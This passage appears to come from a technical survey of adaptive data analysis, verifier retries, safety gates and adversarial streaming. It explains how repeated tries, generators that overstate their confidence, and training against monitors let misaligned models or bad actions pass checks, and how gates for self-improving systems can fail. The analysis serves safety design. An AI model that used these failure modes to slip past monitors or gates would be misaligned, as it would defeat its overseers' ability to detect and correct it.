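These settings were looser than the proof requires. With the proof's own constants, answering a thousand questions to within five points at 95% confidence, with a budget of ten, requires a holdout set of about 69 million items. Drawing a fresh sample for each question would take about 2.1 million items in total. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the constants for direct use, but because of this gap, the evidence for Thresholdout at practical sizes comes more from experiments than from the theorem.

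The budget is a more serious obstacle for anyone who wants to train against a check. Thresholdout suits an analyst who overfits by accident and stops when the algorithm detects it. An optimiser that keeps moving towards whatever the check scores too highly would keep triggering the threshold until the budget ran out and the algorithm stopped answering queries.

### Why the noise has to be random

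Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that any deterministic mechanism, such as rounding every score, fails after on the order of n·log n adaptive questions from an analyst with unlimited computing power. Randomised mechanisms last for about n² questions, though adding noise is harder to run and audit than a deterministic rule.

Their attack uses halving to narrow down which sample the mechanism holds. In the basic version, the population consists of N = 20n equally likely points, and the mechanism's reply depends only on a question's values at the sampled points. The analyst knows the mechanism's program and can run it on each of the N^n samples it might hold. After each reply, the analyst crosses out every candidate sample on which the program would have replied differently. The analyst still has to find questions that always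 eliminate a good share of the candidates.

To find a question that divides the candidates, the analyst considers a series of questions. The first has the value 0 at nearly every point, and each later one changes a single point to 1, until all points have the value 1. If the mechanism is accurate, most candidates lead to a reply near 0 at the start of the series and near 1 at the end. Somewhere in the series, then, are two neighbouring questions where most candidates lead to a reply below one half on the first and above one half on the second. These questions differ at only one point, so the reply can change only for candidates that contain that point. The analyst has arranged the series so that no such point occurs in more than 80% of the remaining candidates. At least 20% therefore lead to the same reply on both questions, so the candidates are divided on at least one of them. Whatever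 the mechanism replies to that question, at least a tenth of the candidates drop out.

For a sample of 1,000 points, the analyst needs about 94,000 questions to reduce the list to a single candidate, whereas n² would be a million. The analyst then asks one question that is 1 on the sampled points and 0 elsewhere, and another that is 1 everywhere. The mechanism must give the same reply to both, although the true average is at most 5% for the first and exactly 100% for the second. Cohen and colleagues extend the attack to mechanisms that inspect the whole question by hiding the real points in a very large domain filled with random values.

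Random noise blocks this elimination because the analyst can no longer work out how the mechanism would have replied for each candidate. A small amount of noise is not enough, because if the mechanism uses b secret random bits, the analyst can treat them as part of the unknown sample and succeed after on the order of n·log n + b questions. A mechanism needs about n² random bits to last for n² questions.

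If secure generators exist, pseudorandom bits are enough against an analyst with realistic computing power. Running the halving attack on 1,000 points, for example, would mean simulating 20,000¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate samples. The mechanism can extract a short random seed from the sample itself, by comparing blocks of sampled points, and stretch it into as many bits as it needs. In practice, an ordinary pseudorandom generator will do, provided that whoever is optimising against the check cannot discover the seed.

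### Assumptions that move the limit

The n² figure leaves out the margin of error, which can matter more than the number of questions. Earlier noise-adding methods needed about √k/ε² sampled points to answer k adaptive questions within a margin of ε. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, reduce this to about √k/ε + 1/ε² and have verified the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The new requirement nearly matches the known lower limit. With 10,000 points and a margin of five percentage points, the number of questions that can be answered rises from about 600 to 250,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

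The gain comes from no longer aiming for the sample average. Gribelyuk and colleagues divide the sample into a hierarchy of blocks and give the points in most blocks adjustable weights. When two neighbouring blocks yield different answers to a question, the mechanism shifts their weights to bring the answers closer together. These corrections are rarer higher in the hierarchy, so the mechanism can protect the upper blocks more strictly without more data.

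One can also count rounds of adaptivity instead of questions. Dwork and colleagues describe an efficient method whose sample grows with r·log k/ε², where r is the number of times the analyst uses earlier answers to choose new questions. Liu and colleagues designed a program analysis that calculates an upper limit on r from the analyst's code without running it. In reinforcement learning, each policy update begins a new round. A thousand updates with 256 rewards each would then need a sample of about 5 million items, leaving out constants, compared with 35 million when counting bits.

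Knowledge of the population can remove the square root. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) assumes a known reference distribution under which no data point is much rarer than in the real population. This fits a developer who can generate prompts freely from a known source but has to pay experts to label them. The mechanism predicts each answer from the reference and its past corrections, and makes a new correction only when the sample reveals an error in the prediction. Few corrections are necessary, so a short transcript describes the whole exchange, and the description-length bound applies. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but also with 1/ε⁴, which is 160,000 at a five-point margin. The method therefore saves data only when the number of questions is enormous.

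Correlation between test items reduces the number of adaptive questions a sample can support. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) allows items to depend on one another but restricts the analyst to questions whose sample average would almost certainly be accurate if the analyst had fixed them in advance. Even with this restriction, methods that add noise to sample averages can answer only about n questions, compared with about n² when the items are independent. The paper's worst-case sample consists of about √n distinct points, each repeated √n times. A benchmark of 10,000 prompts made from 100 templates, with 100 near-identical variants of each, is close to this case and offers little more protection against adaptive questions than 100 independent prompts would.

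## What happens when a system retries, or is replaced, until it passes?

The voting attack works because the attacker learns from the check's results. A system that learns nothing can also get a bad output past a check if it keeps producing new outputs until the check wrongly accepts one. Coding agents work this way when they write one program after another until the tests pass, and so do developers who train one model after another until one passes a safety test.

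### Ten tries at a 5% error rate

Suppose a check wrongly accepts a bad output with probability α. A system submits up to k bad outputs in turn and uses the first one that the check accepts. If the check's errors are independent, it rejects all k outputs with probability (1 − α)^k, so

P(something bad gets through) = 1 − (1 − α)^k.

At α = 5%, the formula gives a 40% chance of at least one wrong admission after ten tries and 92% after 50. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, use it to criticise a common way of certifying robots and other machines that act on a learned system's proposals. Engineers measure how often the safety gate wrongly admits a single proposal and treat that number as the error rate of the whole machine. But the machine tries another proposal after each refusal, so the 5% that is correct for each proposal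 doesn't hold for the whole procedure.

The risk of at least one error also depends on how errors on different tries are related. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of error. If no two errors can occur together, their probabilities add up, and the risk is 50% after ten tries and 100% after 20. If the check makes the same mistake on every output or on none, the risk stays at 5% however often the system tries. If we don't know how the errors are related, we know only that the risk after k tries, each with error probability α, lies between α and the smaller of kα and 1.

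A verifier's errors often cluster in practice. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, had a language model judge 80 runs of a simulated airline agent, which attempted each of 20 tasks four times. The judge wrongly accepted four of the 42 failed runs, and all four came from the same task. If errors were independent at that rate, an agent that failed a task four times would get a run accepted about a third of the time. In this small sample, retrying made no difference, because the judge accepted every failed run on one task and rejected every failed run on the others. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones, are even more consistent. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that they accept the same wrong program every time, so only a different program counts as a new try.

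The formula also needs the right value of α. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured it by giving deliberately damaged work to gates that decide when an AI agent has finished a task. The researchers had used the same 209 damaged items to find and repair faults in the gates until the gates caught every one. That result would put α below 1.8%. When they then froze the gates and tried new kinds of damage, the gates accepted 23.3% of it. Over ten independent tries, the first figure gives a risk of at most 17% that the gates accept damaged work at least once, and the second gives a risk of 93%.

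A log recorded without a gate can hide the effect of retries because it doesn't show what an agent would do after a refusal. *agent-risk* (2026) describes a test of two gates on a log of 7,200 episodes. The researchers had saved the state of the agent's computer before suspicious steps, so they could let the agent continue from those points. If they had counted every refusal as the end of the attempt, they would have approved a gate that failed their approval rule in live runs.

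### Certifying a set of actions at once

Wan and colleagues propose that the gate should certify a whole set of actions before it evaluates any proposal. The gate is *setwise sound* at level α if the probability that this set contains any bad action is at most α. The system can then choose from the set by any method. This is a uniform guarantee for actions, and it covers every possible generator, the paper's term for the system that proposes actions.

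Suppose a robot measures its distance from a wall and is 95% confident that the distance is at least two metres. The gate certifies every forward move shorter than that. If the measurement is right, all these moves are safe. If it is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time, some of them may be unsafe. A planner can propose a thousand moves without raising this risk, because they all depend on the same measurement. If the gate instead ran ten separate tests, each with an independent 5% chance of error, it would certify at least one unsafe action up to about 40% of the time.

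Setwise soundness is enough because the machine carries out only actions from the certified set. Whenever it carries out a bad action, the set must have contained one, so the probability of carrying out a bad action can't exceed the probability that the set contains one. The condition is also necessary because the bound must hold for every generator, including one with access to the true state of the world that picks a bad action whenever the set contains one. For this generator the two probabilities are equal, so the bound must also apply to the probability that the set contains a bad action.

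The equivalence concerns actions that the designers have not shown to be safe. Such an action may be harmless, so a machine can be safe without a setwise sound gate, but it has no guarantee that would still hold if the generator changed.

The gate must also be impossible to bypass, so the machine carries out a proposal only if it belongs to the certified set and otherwise switches to a separately certified fallback, such as stopping. The generator must not be able to enlarge the set. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that waives its test when the generator reports high confidence. A generator can avoid that test by always reporting high confidence. A gate may safely use the generator's suggestions to narrow the set.

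The 5% applies to one decision, so a machine that makes many decisions needs a guarantee that covers all of them together. Designers can add up the risks of successive decisions, or use an estimation method whose error bound covers the entire period. Wan and colleagues recommend using statistics only to estimate the machine's situation, then calculating the safe actions by a fixed rule, which adds no errors of its own. This suits a robot, because its designers can calculate where each move will take it. Developers of a coding agent usually can't calculate which of all possible programs are safe, so they have to go back to testing individual outputs.

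Even a perfect calculation can't make up for missing information. Suppose an agent wants to delete a file, which is safe if a backup exists and harmful otherwise, and the gate can't see whether there is one. Because the gate receives the same information in both cases, it must permit the deletion equally often in both. In general, Wan and colleagues prove that

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1,

where ᾱ is the probability that the certified set contains a bad action when the situation is dangerous, β is the probability that the gate withholds the useful action when it is safe, and δ measures how well the gate's observations distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With δ = 0, a gate that keeps ᾱ at 5% has to refuse at least 95% of the harmless deletions. With δ = 0.5, it has to refuse at least 45%. Designers can avoid the dilemma by ensuring in advance that a backup always exists,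 or by permitting only actions that are safe in either case, such as moving the file to an archive.

### Three ways to use an alignment test

Matt MacDermott applied similar reasoning to whole models in a thought experiment. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses it in an essay on whether developers should penalise bad signs in a model's written chain of thought. In the experiment, a developer has a long list of training ideas. A random idea from the list produces an aligned model, one that does what its developers intend, only 10% of the time. The developer also has a test that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

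If the developer trains one model and releases it only if it passes, the probability of releasing an aligned model is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. The probability of releasing a misaligned one is 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 9%. The remaining 82% of the time, the model fails and the developer releases nothing.

The developer may instead discard each model that fails and try another random idea until one passes. This takes five or six models on average. Aligned and misaligned models are equally likely to be the first to pass, so the released model is misaligned 50% of the time.

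Alternatively, the developer can add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. MacDermott assumes that a small change to the parameters of a misaligned model that fails the test would let it pass while remaining misaligned. Training is then likely to make that change, in which case nearly every model passes and about 90% are misaligned, the same share as without the test. This result rests on a judgement about how training would behave, whereas the other two follow from the assumed probabilities.

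| Procedure | Releases an aligned model | Releases a misaligned model | Releases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| Up to ten draws | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Draws until a pass | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Training against the test | about 10% | about 90% | about 0% |

At first sight the 50% contradicts the retry formula, in which the risk climbs towards 100%. The formula assumes that every candidate is bad. If no idea on the list worked, ten draws with this test would release a misaligned model 65% of the time, and the figure would approach 100% with more draws. On MacDermott's list, an aligned model can pass first and end the search. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of ending up with a good candidate after at most N tries:

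S = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N),

where a is the probability that a single candidate is good and the check accepts it, and s is the probability that the check accepts a candidate at all. Here a = 0.09 and s = 0.18, so S approaches 0.09/0.18, or 50%.

Random redrawing therefore raises the probability of releasing a misaligned model from 9% to 50%, but a pass is equally informative whether it comes on the first draw or the tenth. The developer can still say that half of all passing models are aligned, but could not say this if the models had been trained against the test.

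### Objections to the thought experiment

The calculation treats the training ideas as independent, but the same community of researchers devises them all and applies them to similar models, so they may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that half the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. A random idea still works 10% of the time, and a model that passes on the first draw still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But drawing until a model passes produces an aligned one only 18% of the time, because if no idea works, the search continues until a misaligned model passes. A model that passes on the sixth draw, after five failures, has only a 6% chance of being aligned, since the failures are evidence that no idea works. A developer can limit this risk by deciding beforehand to give up after a few failures.

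Low base rates are another difficulty. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model is aligned 2% of the time. Combining several tests would help. On MacDermott's original list, a model that passes two 90% tests with independent errors is aligned 90% of the time, although the developer would have to train about 11 models to find one that passes. But independent errors are hard to obtain. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

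Researchers also usually build on whatever scored well instead of choosing their next idea at random, which brings back the leaks from a reused test sample. Suppose a check consists of 20 separate tests, and a bad output passes each with a probability of one half. A system that starts afresh each time needs about a million tries to pass all 20. If it learns which tests it failed and can redo only the corresponding parts, it needs about six tries, and the output can be just as bad. Ordinary research on models lies somewhere between random redrawing and this kind of search. Reused benchmarks have held up well, which suggests that it is often closer to random redrawing, at least when developers aren't trying to defeat the test.

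A more basic reply is that training on a test can be worth the loss of information. By Bayes' rule,

odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test.

Passing a test kept out of training multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. If training makes every model pass, passing no longer changes the odds, but the training itself may have already improved them. To match the held-out test, training would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to at least 50%. This might happen if the test is hard to fool early in training, when the model is still weak, and if good habits formed then persist. It is less plausible if, as MacDermott assumes, a small change in the parameters can defeat the test at any stage.

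Cost can also favour training on the test. When each training run is very expensive, a developer may be unable to discard four or five finished models. A developer who can afford only one run, and will release the model whatever the test result, gains nothing from a held-out test. For that developer, all that matters is how likely the training method is to produce an aligned model.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that developers already train on imperfect measures of good behaviour, such as a judge's opinion of the model's answers. He considers it an empirical question which measures are safe to use. Bronson Schoen replied that developers need a detector kept out of training to tell whether bad behaviour has disappeared or become harder to see. The essay recommends training on some measures and reserving others for evaluation, but warns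 that holding a measure back helps little if it tends to fail in the same cases as the measures used in training. Experiments with lie detectors have produced both honest and evasive models, depending on the training conditions.

### The ceiling on resampling

Developers most often redraw individual answers. A language model writes many solutions to a problem, and a verifier picks one that seems correct. Iyengar's formula sets a ceiling of a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and more computing can't raise it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming problems. They used the usual unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs were correct.

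Programs that passed the usual tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several of these models, the ceiling was lower than the share of problems that GPT-4o, a stronger model of the time, solved in a single try, so even unlimited retries could not have closed the gap. A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a program that checks formal proofs, imposes no such ceiling, and its wrong rejections mostly just mean more tries are needed.

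When wrong answers do harm, the best number of tries can be very small. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of four points, an accepted program has to be correct more than 80% of the time to be worth using. At that penalty, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison, even if computing was free. With a large enough penalty, it was best not to try at all.

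Programs that pass on later tries are less reliable because models solve the easy problems within a few tries. A program that first passes on the fiftieth try is usually an answer to a hard problem, where wrong programs are more common. The sixth draw from a doubtful list of training ideas is unreliable for the same reason. Reliability fell sharply on later tries for Llama 3.1 70B and much less for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

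Uneven difficulty also makes retries less productive than the average success rate suggests. Iyengar examined a model that answered correctly in 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

The ceiling hardly matters when there are few tries and the rate of wrong acceptance is low. Iyengar proves that wrong acceptances reduce the success rate by at most the number of tries times the average rate of wrong acceptance. For ten tries and a rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point.

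If a system stops at the first answer its verifier accepts, retries can't correct an answer that was accepted by mistake. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) calculates the best score that retries could achieve given the first answers. If the verifier wrongly accepts the first answer on 12 of 100 tasks, the system never retries those 12, so the final score can't exceed 88 even if every retry succeeds.

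Asking several judges and taking a majority vote may lower the ceiling. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and each judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time. One in five wrong answers is plausible, and each judge accepts a plausible wrong answer 70% of the time. The judges always reject the other wrong answers. With a single judge, 87% of the accepted answers are correct. A majority of a very large panel accepts every correct answer but also every plausible wrong one, so the share of correct answers falls to 83%. Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the ceiling whenever they increase wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. With real judges, extra votes lowered the ceiling on a set of mathematics problems, but not on a set of difficult science questions.

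### A system that keeps being replaced

Developers who keep updating a system submit a new candidate to the check with each update. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) considers an AI system that keeps proposing changes to itself and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. If the gate wrongly accepts bad changes at a fixed rate and its errors are independent, an endless series of bad proposals will eventually get one through. To keep the lifetime risk low, the gate has to become stricter quickly enough that its rates of wrong acceptance add up to a small total. Rates of 5%, 5%/4, 5%/9 and so on add up to 8.2%, but rates of 5%, 5%/2, 5%/3 and so on fall too slowly to have a finite sum.

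A gate that scores each change and accepts those above a cut-off can become stricter only by raising the cut-off, which also excludes good changes. Scrivens calculates the effect for a million proposals when the rates of wrong acceptance add up to one. Even if every proposal were good, the best gate of this kind would accept only about 87 of them. A method that proved changes safe could accept about 500,000.

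The figure of 87 depends heavily on how well the scores separate good changes from bad ones. It assumes that the average scores of the two groups are one standard deviation apart. At three standard deviations, the same formula gives about 40,000. Methods that instead prove each change safe are still at an early stage. Scrivens's method accepts a change only if the new parameters are close enough to those of a version known to be safe. It relies on a limit to how fast behaviour can vary with the parameters. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it accepted 35% of good changes, but the limit was partly estimated rather than proven.

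The harm from a wrongly accepted change also depends on whether the developer can undo the change. When Wang and Qi restored a saved copy of an agent's instructions, its behaviour returned to normal. When they discarded the copy and had the system generate a correction, the agent still behaved differently from the original. Such a correction also has to pass the same gate that accepted the mistake. Even restoring the copy doesn't reverse what the agent did while the changes were in use. During that time, the changes altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond the normal variation between runs.

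## Can a source that sees the sample being drawn make it unrepresentative?

In the cases so far, the population stayed the same while a policy or its developer adapted to the sample. Sometimes the population also reacts to the sampling. For example, a navigation app estimates congestion from a sample of drivers and then directs other drivers to quieter roads, which changes the traffic it is measuring. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain why the usual theorems don't apply, since they assume that the sample has no effect on the population.

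In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) study the worst case as a game. A source sends a stream of n items, one at a time. The sampler keeps each item with probability p, and the source sees whether it was kept before choosing the next one. The source wins if the final sample is unrepresentative of the stream.

### The bisection strategy

Suppose the source can send any whole number between 0 and 256. It starts with the midpoint, 128. Whenever the sampler keeps a number, the source moves to the part of the range above it, and otherwise to the part below it. It then sends the midpoint of the new range. One possible run with eight items looks like this:

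| Item | Range | Number sent | Sampler's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–256 | 128 | rejects |
| 2 | 0–128 | 64 | keeps |
| 3 | 64–128 | 96 | rejects |
| 4 | 64–96 | 80 | rejects |
| 5 | 64–80 | 72 | keeps |
| 6 | 72–80 | 76 | rejects |
| 7 | 72–76 | 74 | keeps |
| 8 | 74–76 | 75 | rejects |

Sorted, the stream is 64, 72, 74, 75, 76, 80, 96 and 128, and the sampler kept the three smallest numbers. The sample median, 72, is only the second smallest number in the stream. Other coin tosses would have led to the same pattern, because each new number is larger than every number the sampler has kept and smaller than every number it has rejected. If the source sends 10,000 numbers and the sampler keeps 1% of them, the sample consists of roughly the 100 smallest. Its median is then near the 50th smallest number in the stream, when it should be near the 5,000th.

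The source only uses past coin tosses to decide where to place the next number. It never predicts a toss, and the sampler treats every number alike.

Reservoir sampling, which keeps a sample of fixed size k, is almost as vulnerable. The sampler keeps the first k items, then admits the i-th item with probability k/i and discards a random member of the sample to make room. With a reservoir of 100 and a stream of a million items, the sampler admits about 1,000 items in total. Under the bisection strategy, these are the smallest in the stream, so the final sample comes entirely from the lowest 0.1%.

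### A list of properties fixed in advance

An assessor usually wants to know what share of a stream has some property, such as "at most 100" for numbers or "asks about medicine" for requests. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call the list of relevant properties R and its length |R|. They call a sample representative if, for every property in R, the share in the sample is within ε of the share in the stream.

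If the list contains a single property, the source can do little to make the sample unrepresentative. We can measure how over-represented the property is with a running score that changes only when an item with the property arrives. If the sampler keeps each item with probability p = 1%, the score rises by 99 when it keeps such an item and falls by 1 when it rejects one. The average change is 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. The source can choose when to send such an item but can't influence the sampler's random choice, like a gambler who decides when to bet on a fair game. This kind of score is a martingale, and it rarely strays far from zero whatever the source does. For a reservoir of k items, the probability of an error above ε is at most 2·exp(−ε²k/2).

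In the run with eight items, every sampled item is at most 74, but only three-eighths of the stream is, so the sample badly misrepresents that property. Nobody could have known to put this property on a short list beforehand, because the coin tosses determined the dividing line. As with policies chosen after a test, a guarantee for one fixed property doesn't cover a property that depends on the draws.

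To cover the whole list, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev multiply the failure probability by |R|. The total is at most δ if

k ≥ 2·(ln|R| + ln(2/δ)) / ε².

For a million properties, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the two logarithms are 13.8 and 5.3, and 2/ε² is 800, so the reservoir needs about 15,300 items. It would need about 4,200 for one property and about 20,800 for a billion. The length of the stream doesn't matter. If the stream were fixed in advance, the requirement for a million properties would be about 3,800 items by Hoeffding's inequality, so the proven requirement is four times as large when the source can react.

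The gap can be much wider for very long lists. For a fixed stream, the required sample size is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the list's *VC dimension*, the largest number of items that its properties can separate in every possible way. Properties of the form "at most b" can include or exclude any single number, but given two numbers, no such property includes the larger and excludes the smaller. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, even if b can take infinitely many values, so a sample of constant size estimates all the quantiles at once. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that the same list can require a sample of at least the order of ln|R|/ln n against an adaptive source.

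An assessor may also want the sample to be representative throughout the stream, not just at the end. A slightly larger reservoir achieves this. The required size gains a term that grows with ln ln n, which is only about 3 for a stream of a billion items.

### Why the attack needs so many possible items

Each halving uses one binary digit. Eight items took a range of 256, and 1,000 items would take a range of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If there are only a million possible numbers, the source can no longer halve the range after about 20 items.

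When the sampler keeps few items, the source needs a smaller range if it sends a number near the top of the range. The sampler will probably reject that number, and the source then loses only a small part of the range. With 10,000 items and p = 1%, this reduces the range it needs from about 10³⁰¹⁰ to about 10²⁴³. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev regard the halving attack as unrealistic because storing one number would take about as many bits as there are items in the stream.

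That argument is less reassuring for text, because there are about 10²⁴³ strings of 172 letters and the source could use alphabetical order instead of numerical order. The protection then has to come from the list of properties the assessor measures. To estimate the shares of 10,000 categories, all defined before sampling begins, the assessor needs a reservoir of about 11,600 texts, however many texts are possible.

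### Which infinite lists are safe

A finite list of properties is sufficient, but not always necessary, for a sample of fixed size to stay representative against an adaptive source. Alon and colleagues identified exactly which lists allow this, using a guessing game from *online learning*. An opponent shows a learner one item at a time. The learner guesses whether each item has a hidden property from the list, and the opponent then announces the answer. The opponent may make up the answers along the way, as long as some property on the list is consistent with all of them. The *Littlestone dimension* of the list is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on even the best learner.

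If the properties are "at most b" for a million values of b, the opponent can force 19 mistakes by always asking about the middle of the remaining range and declaring the guess wrong. If b can take infinitely many values, there is no limit to the number of mistakes. Alon and colleagues point out that the attack on sampling uses the same sequence of questions, with the sampler's coin tosses in place of wrong guesses.

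For the properties "equal to b", a learner who keeps answering "no" makes one mistake and then knows b, so the Littlestone dimension is 1, however many values there are. Although both lists have a VC dimension of 1, a source with unlimited room can make the sample median useless but can't hide an item that appears often in the stream.

In general, a sample of fixed size suffices exactly when the Littlestone dimension D is finite, and the size grows with (D + ln(1/δ))/ε². D is never smaller than the VC dimension (Dogariu and Yu, 2023, *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning*). It is at most log₂|R|, because each pattern of answers in the game needs a different property to fit it. The result therefore covers every finite list, but Alon and colleagues do not specify the constant factor, so the formula with ln|R| is more useful for calculating a sample size.

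Sampling and learning are connected because both can fail when a property fits random coin tosses too well. If the answers in the guessing game are coin tosses, every learner is right half the time on average, while the best property in hindsight does better the more closely it matches the tosses. In sampling, the tosses decide which items to keep, so a property that matches them is over-represented in the sample. Alon and colleagues used this connection to show how many more mistakes the best learner makes than the best property when the answers need not fit any property perfectly. Over T rounds, this excess grows as √(DT), which settled a question open since 2009.

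### A sketch whose random signs never change

The sampler tosses a new coin for every item, so even a source that has seen the entire sample knows nothing about the next decision. Many algorithms instead draw all their randomness at the start. The standard example is the AMS sketch, which Noga Alon, Yossi Matias and Mario Szegedy devised to summarise long streams of data in very little memory. It is the random-sign method for squared length from the beginning of the report. In network monitoring, for example, the entries of the list might count the packets sent to each address. If entry x_i has the sign s_i, the estimate works out as

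(Σ s_i·x_i)² = Σ x_i² + Σ_{i≠j} s_i·s_j·x_i·x_j.

The first term on the right is the true squared length. If the signs are independent of the counts, each product s_i·s_j in the second term is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the term averages to zero. A full sketch averages t such estimates, each with its own signs, which gives a relative error of about 1/√t.

Woodruff and Zhou describe an attack by a source that sees only the published estimates and can only increase the counts. With a single set of signs, the source can start by setting one count to 10, which gives a correct estimate of 100. It then adds 1 to a new count. If the estimate rises to 121, the new sign agrees with the sum, and the source leaves that count at 1. If the estimate falls to 81, the sign opposes the sum, so the source adds another 1 and the estimate drops to 64. Suppose the source does this with 20 new counts whose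 signs alternately agree with and oppose the sum. Each pair moves the sum 1 closer to zero, so after ten pairs the estimate is 0, while the true squared length is 10² + 10·1² + 10·2² = 150.

Averaging over more sets of signs delays the attack but doesn't prevent it, whereas a larger reservoir can make a sample safe. If a sketch has t sets, and t is below a constant fraction of the number of counts, an attacker can push the estimate below half the true value with 90% probability using a number of updates proportional to t. The signs are drawn once and then stay fixed, like the errors of a learned verifier, and each published estimate reveals a little more about them.

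### Three repairs

A deterministic algorithm that is accurate on every fixed stream is also accurate against an adaptive source, because the source could have worked out all its replies beforehand. For many problems, however, no deterministic algorithm works in little memory. Woodruff and Zhou survey three general ways to protect a randomised algorithm, all of which rely on the fact that a rough estimate seldom needs to change. If a stream consists of a million additions of 1, the squared length can't exceed 10¹², or about 2⁴⁰, so an estimate that only has to be right within a factor of two changes about 40 times.

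*Sketch switching* runs many independent copies of the sketch on the same stream. The algorithm publishes an estimate and repeats it until the copy in use shows that it has become too inaccurate. It then publishes a new estimate from that copy, retires the copy and moves on to the next. Until the estimate changes, the source learns only that the old one is still good enough, which gives it little information it could use against the current copy. The method needs one copy for each change in the published estimate, which means about 40 copies here and nearly 300 for an accuracy of 10%.

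The second repair, *bounded computation paths*, keeps one sketch but makes it much more reliable. Like the description-length bound for test samples, it counts the possible histories. If the replies change at most 40 times in a million steps, there are about 10¹⁹² histories, and each leads to one fixed stream. A sketch that fails on each fixed stream with probability below 10⁻¹⁹⁴ therefore fails against an adaptive source at most 1% of the time. Memory grows only with the logarithm of the inverse failure probability, so this sketch needs only about 100 times the memory of one that fails on each fixed stream with probability 1%.

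The third repair uses differential privacy to protect the random signs, much as it protected the test items in a reused test. The algorithm runs several copies and publishes a noisy version of their median estimate, so no single copy has much influence on the result. The number of copies grows roughly with the square root of the number of changes, so 10,000 changes require on the order of 100 copies, compared with 10,000 for switching.

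These methods originally needed extra memory, but for streams that only add items, later work has removed nearly all of the extra memory that comes with higher accuracy. They perform poorly when the correct answer changes often. If a source can also delete items, it can repeatedly add and remove a single item. The squared length then alternates between 1 and 0, and any estimate with a bounded relative error has to change each time. A million updates can force a million changes, which would require a million copies with switching or about 1,000 with privacy. On long streams, the methods can use more memory than storing all the counts. By the same reasoning, a developer protecting a learned verifier by switching would need fresh copies very often, because the scores in a training run change at almost every step.

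### Fresh randomness in the middle of the stream

For streams with deletions, many researchers believed that any robust method would need memory proportional to the number of counts, n. This is true of every *linear sketch*, a method that, like AMS, stores only fixed weighted sums of the counts. The source can gradually work out the weights from the replies and then construct a stream on which the sketch fails. In *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) disproved the general conjecture with an algorithm that is not a linear sketch and draws new random signs while the stream is running.

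Suppose an older sketch has summarised the list of counts z up to some moment, and a new sketch starts there and records only the later changes q. The squared length of the current list is

|z + q|² = |z|² + |q|² + 2·(z·q).

The older sketch supplies the first term and the new one supplies the second, but the last term is missing because the new sketch has no record of z. The algorithm can ignore this term if q points in a direction unrelated to z, since the term is then small. When the term is large, q is partly aligned with z and so carries information about it. The algorithm uses the older sketch to detect the error caused by the missing term, then adds a suitable multiple of q to a running approximation of z. As the approximation improves, errors become rarer, and the algorithm seldom has to reveal anything that depends on the older sketch's signs.

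With this method, the memory needed to estimate squared length grows only with a power of log n. *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives similarly accurate estimates for a family of related quantities, including the number of distinct items in the stream. High accuracy still took a lot of memory, since the first method's memory grew with 1/ε⁴, or 160,000 for an error of 5%. In November 2026, Gribelyuk and colleagues reduced this to 1/ε², or 400, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about what an ordinary sketch needs for a fixed stream. Their algorithm arranges sketches in a tree so that each handles only about 1/ε² adaptive queries, as many as a sketch of that size can withstand before the best known attack breaks it.

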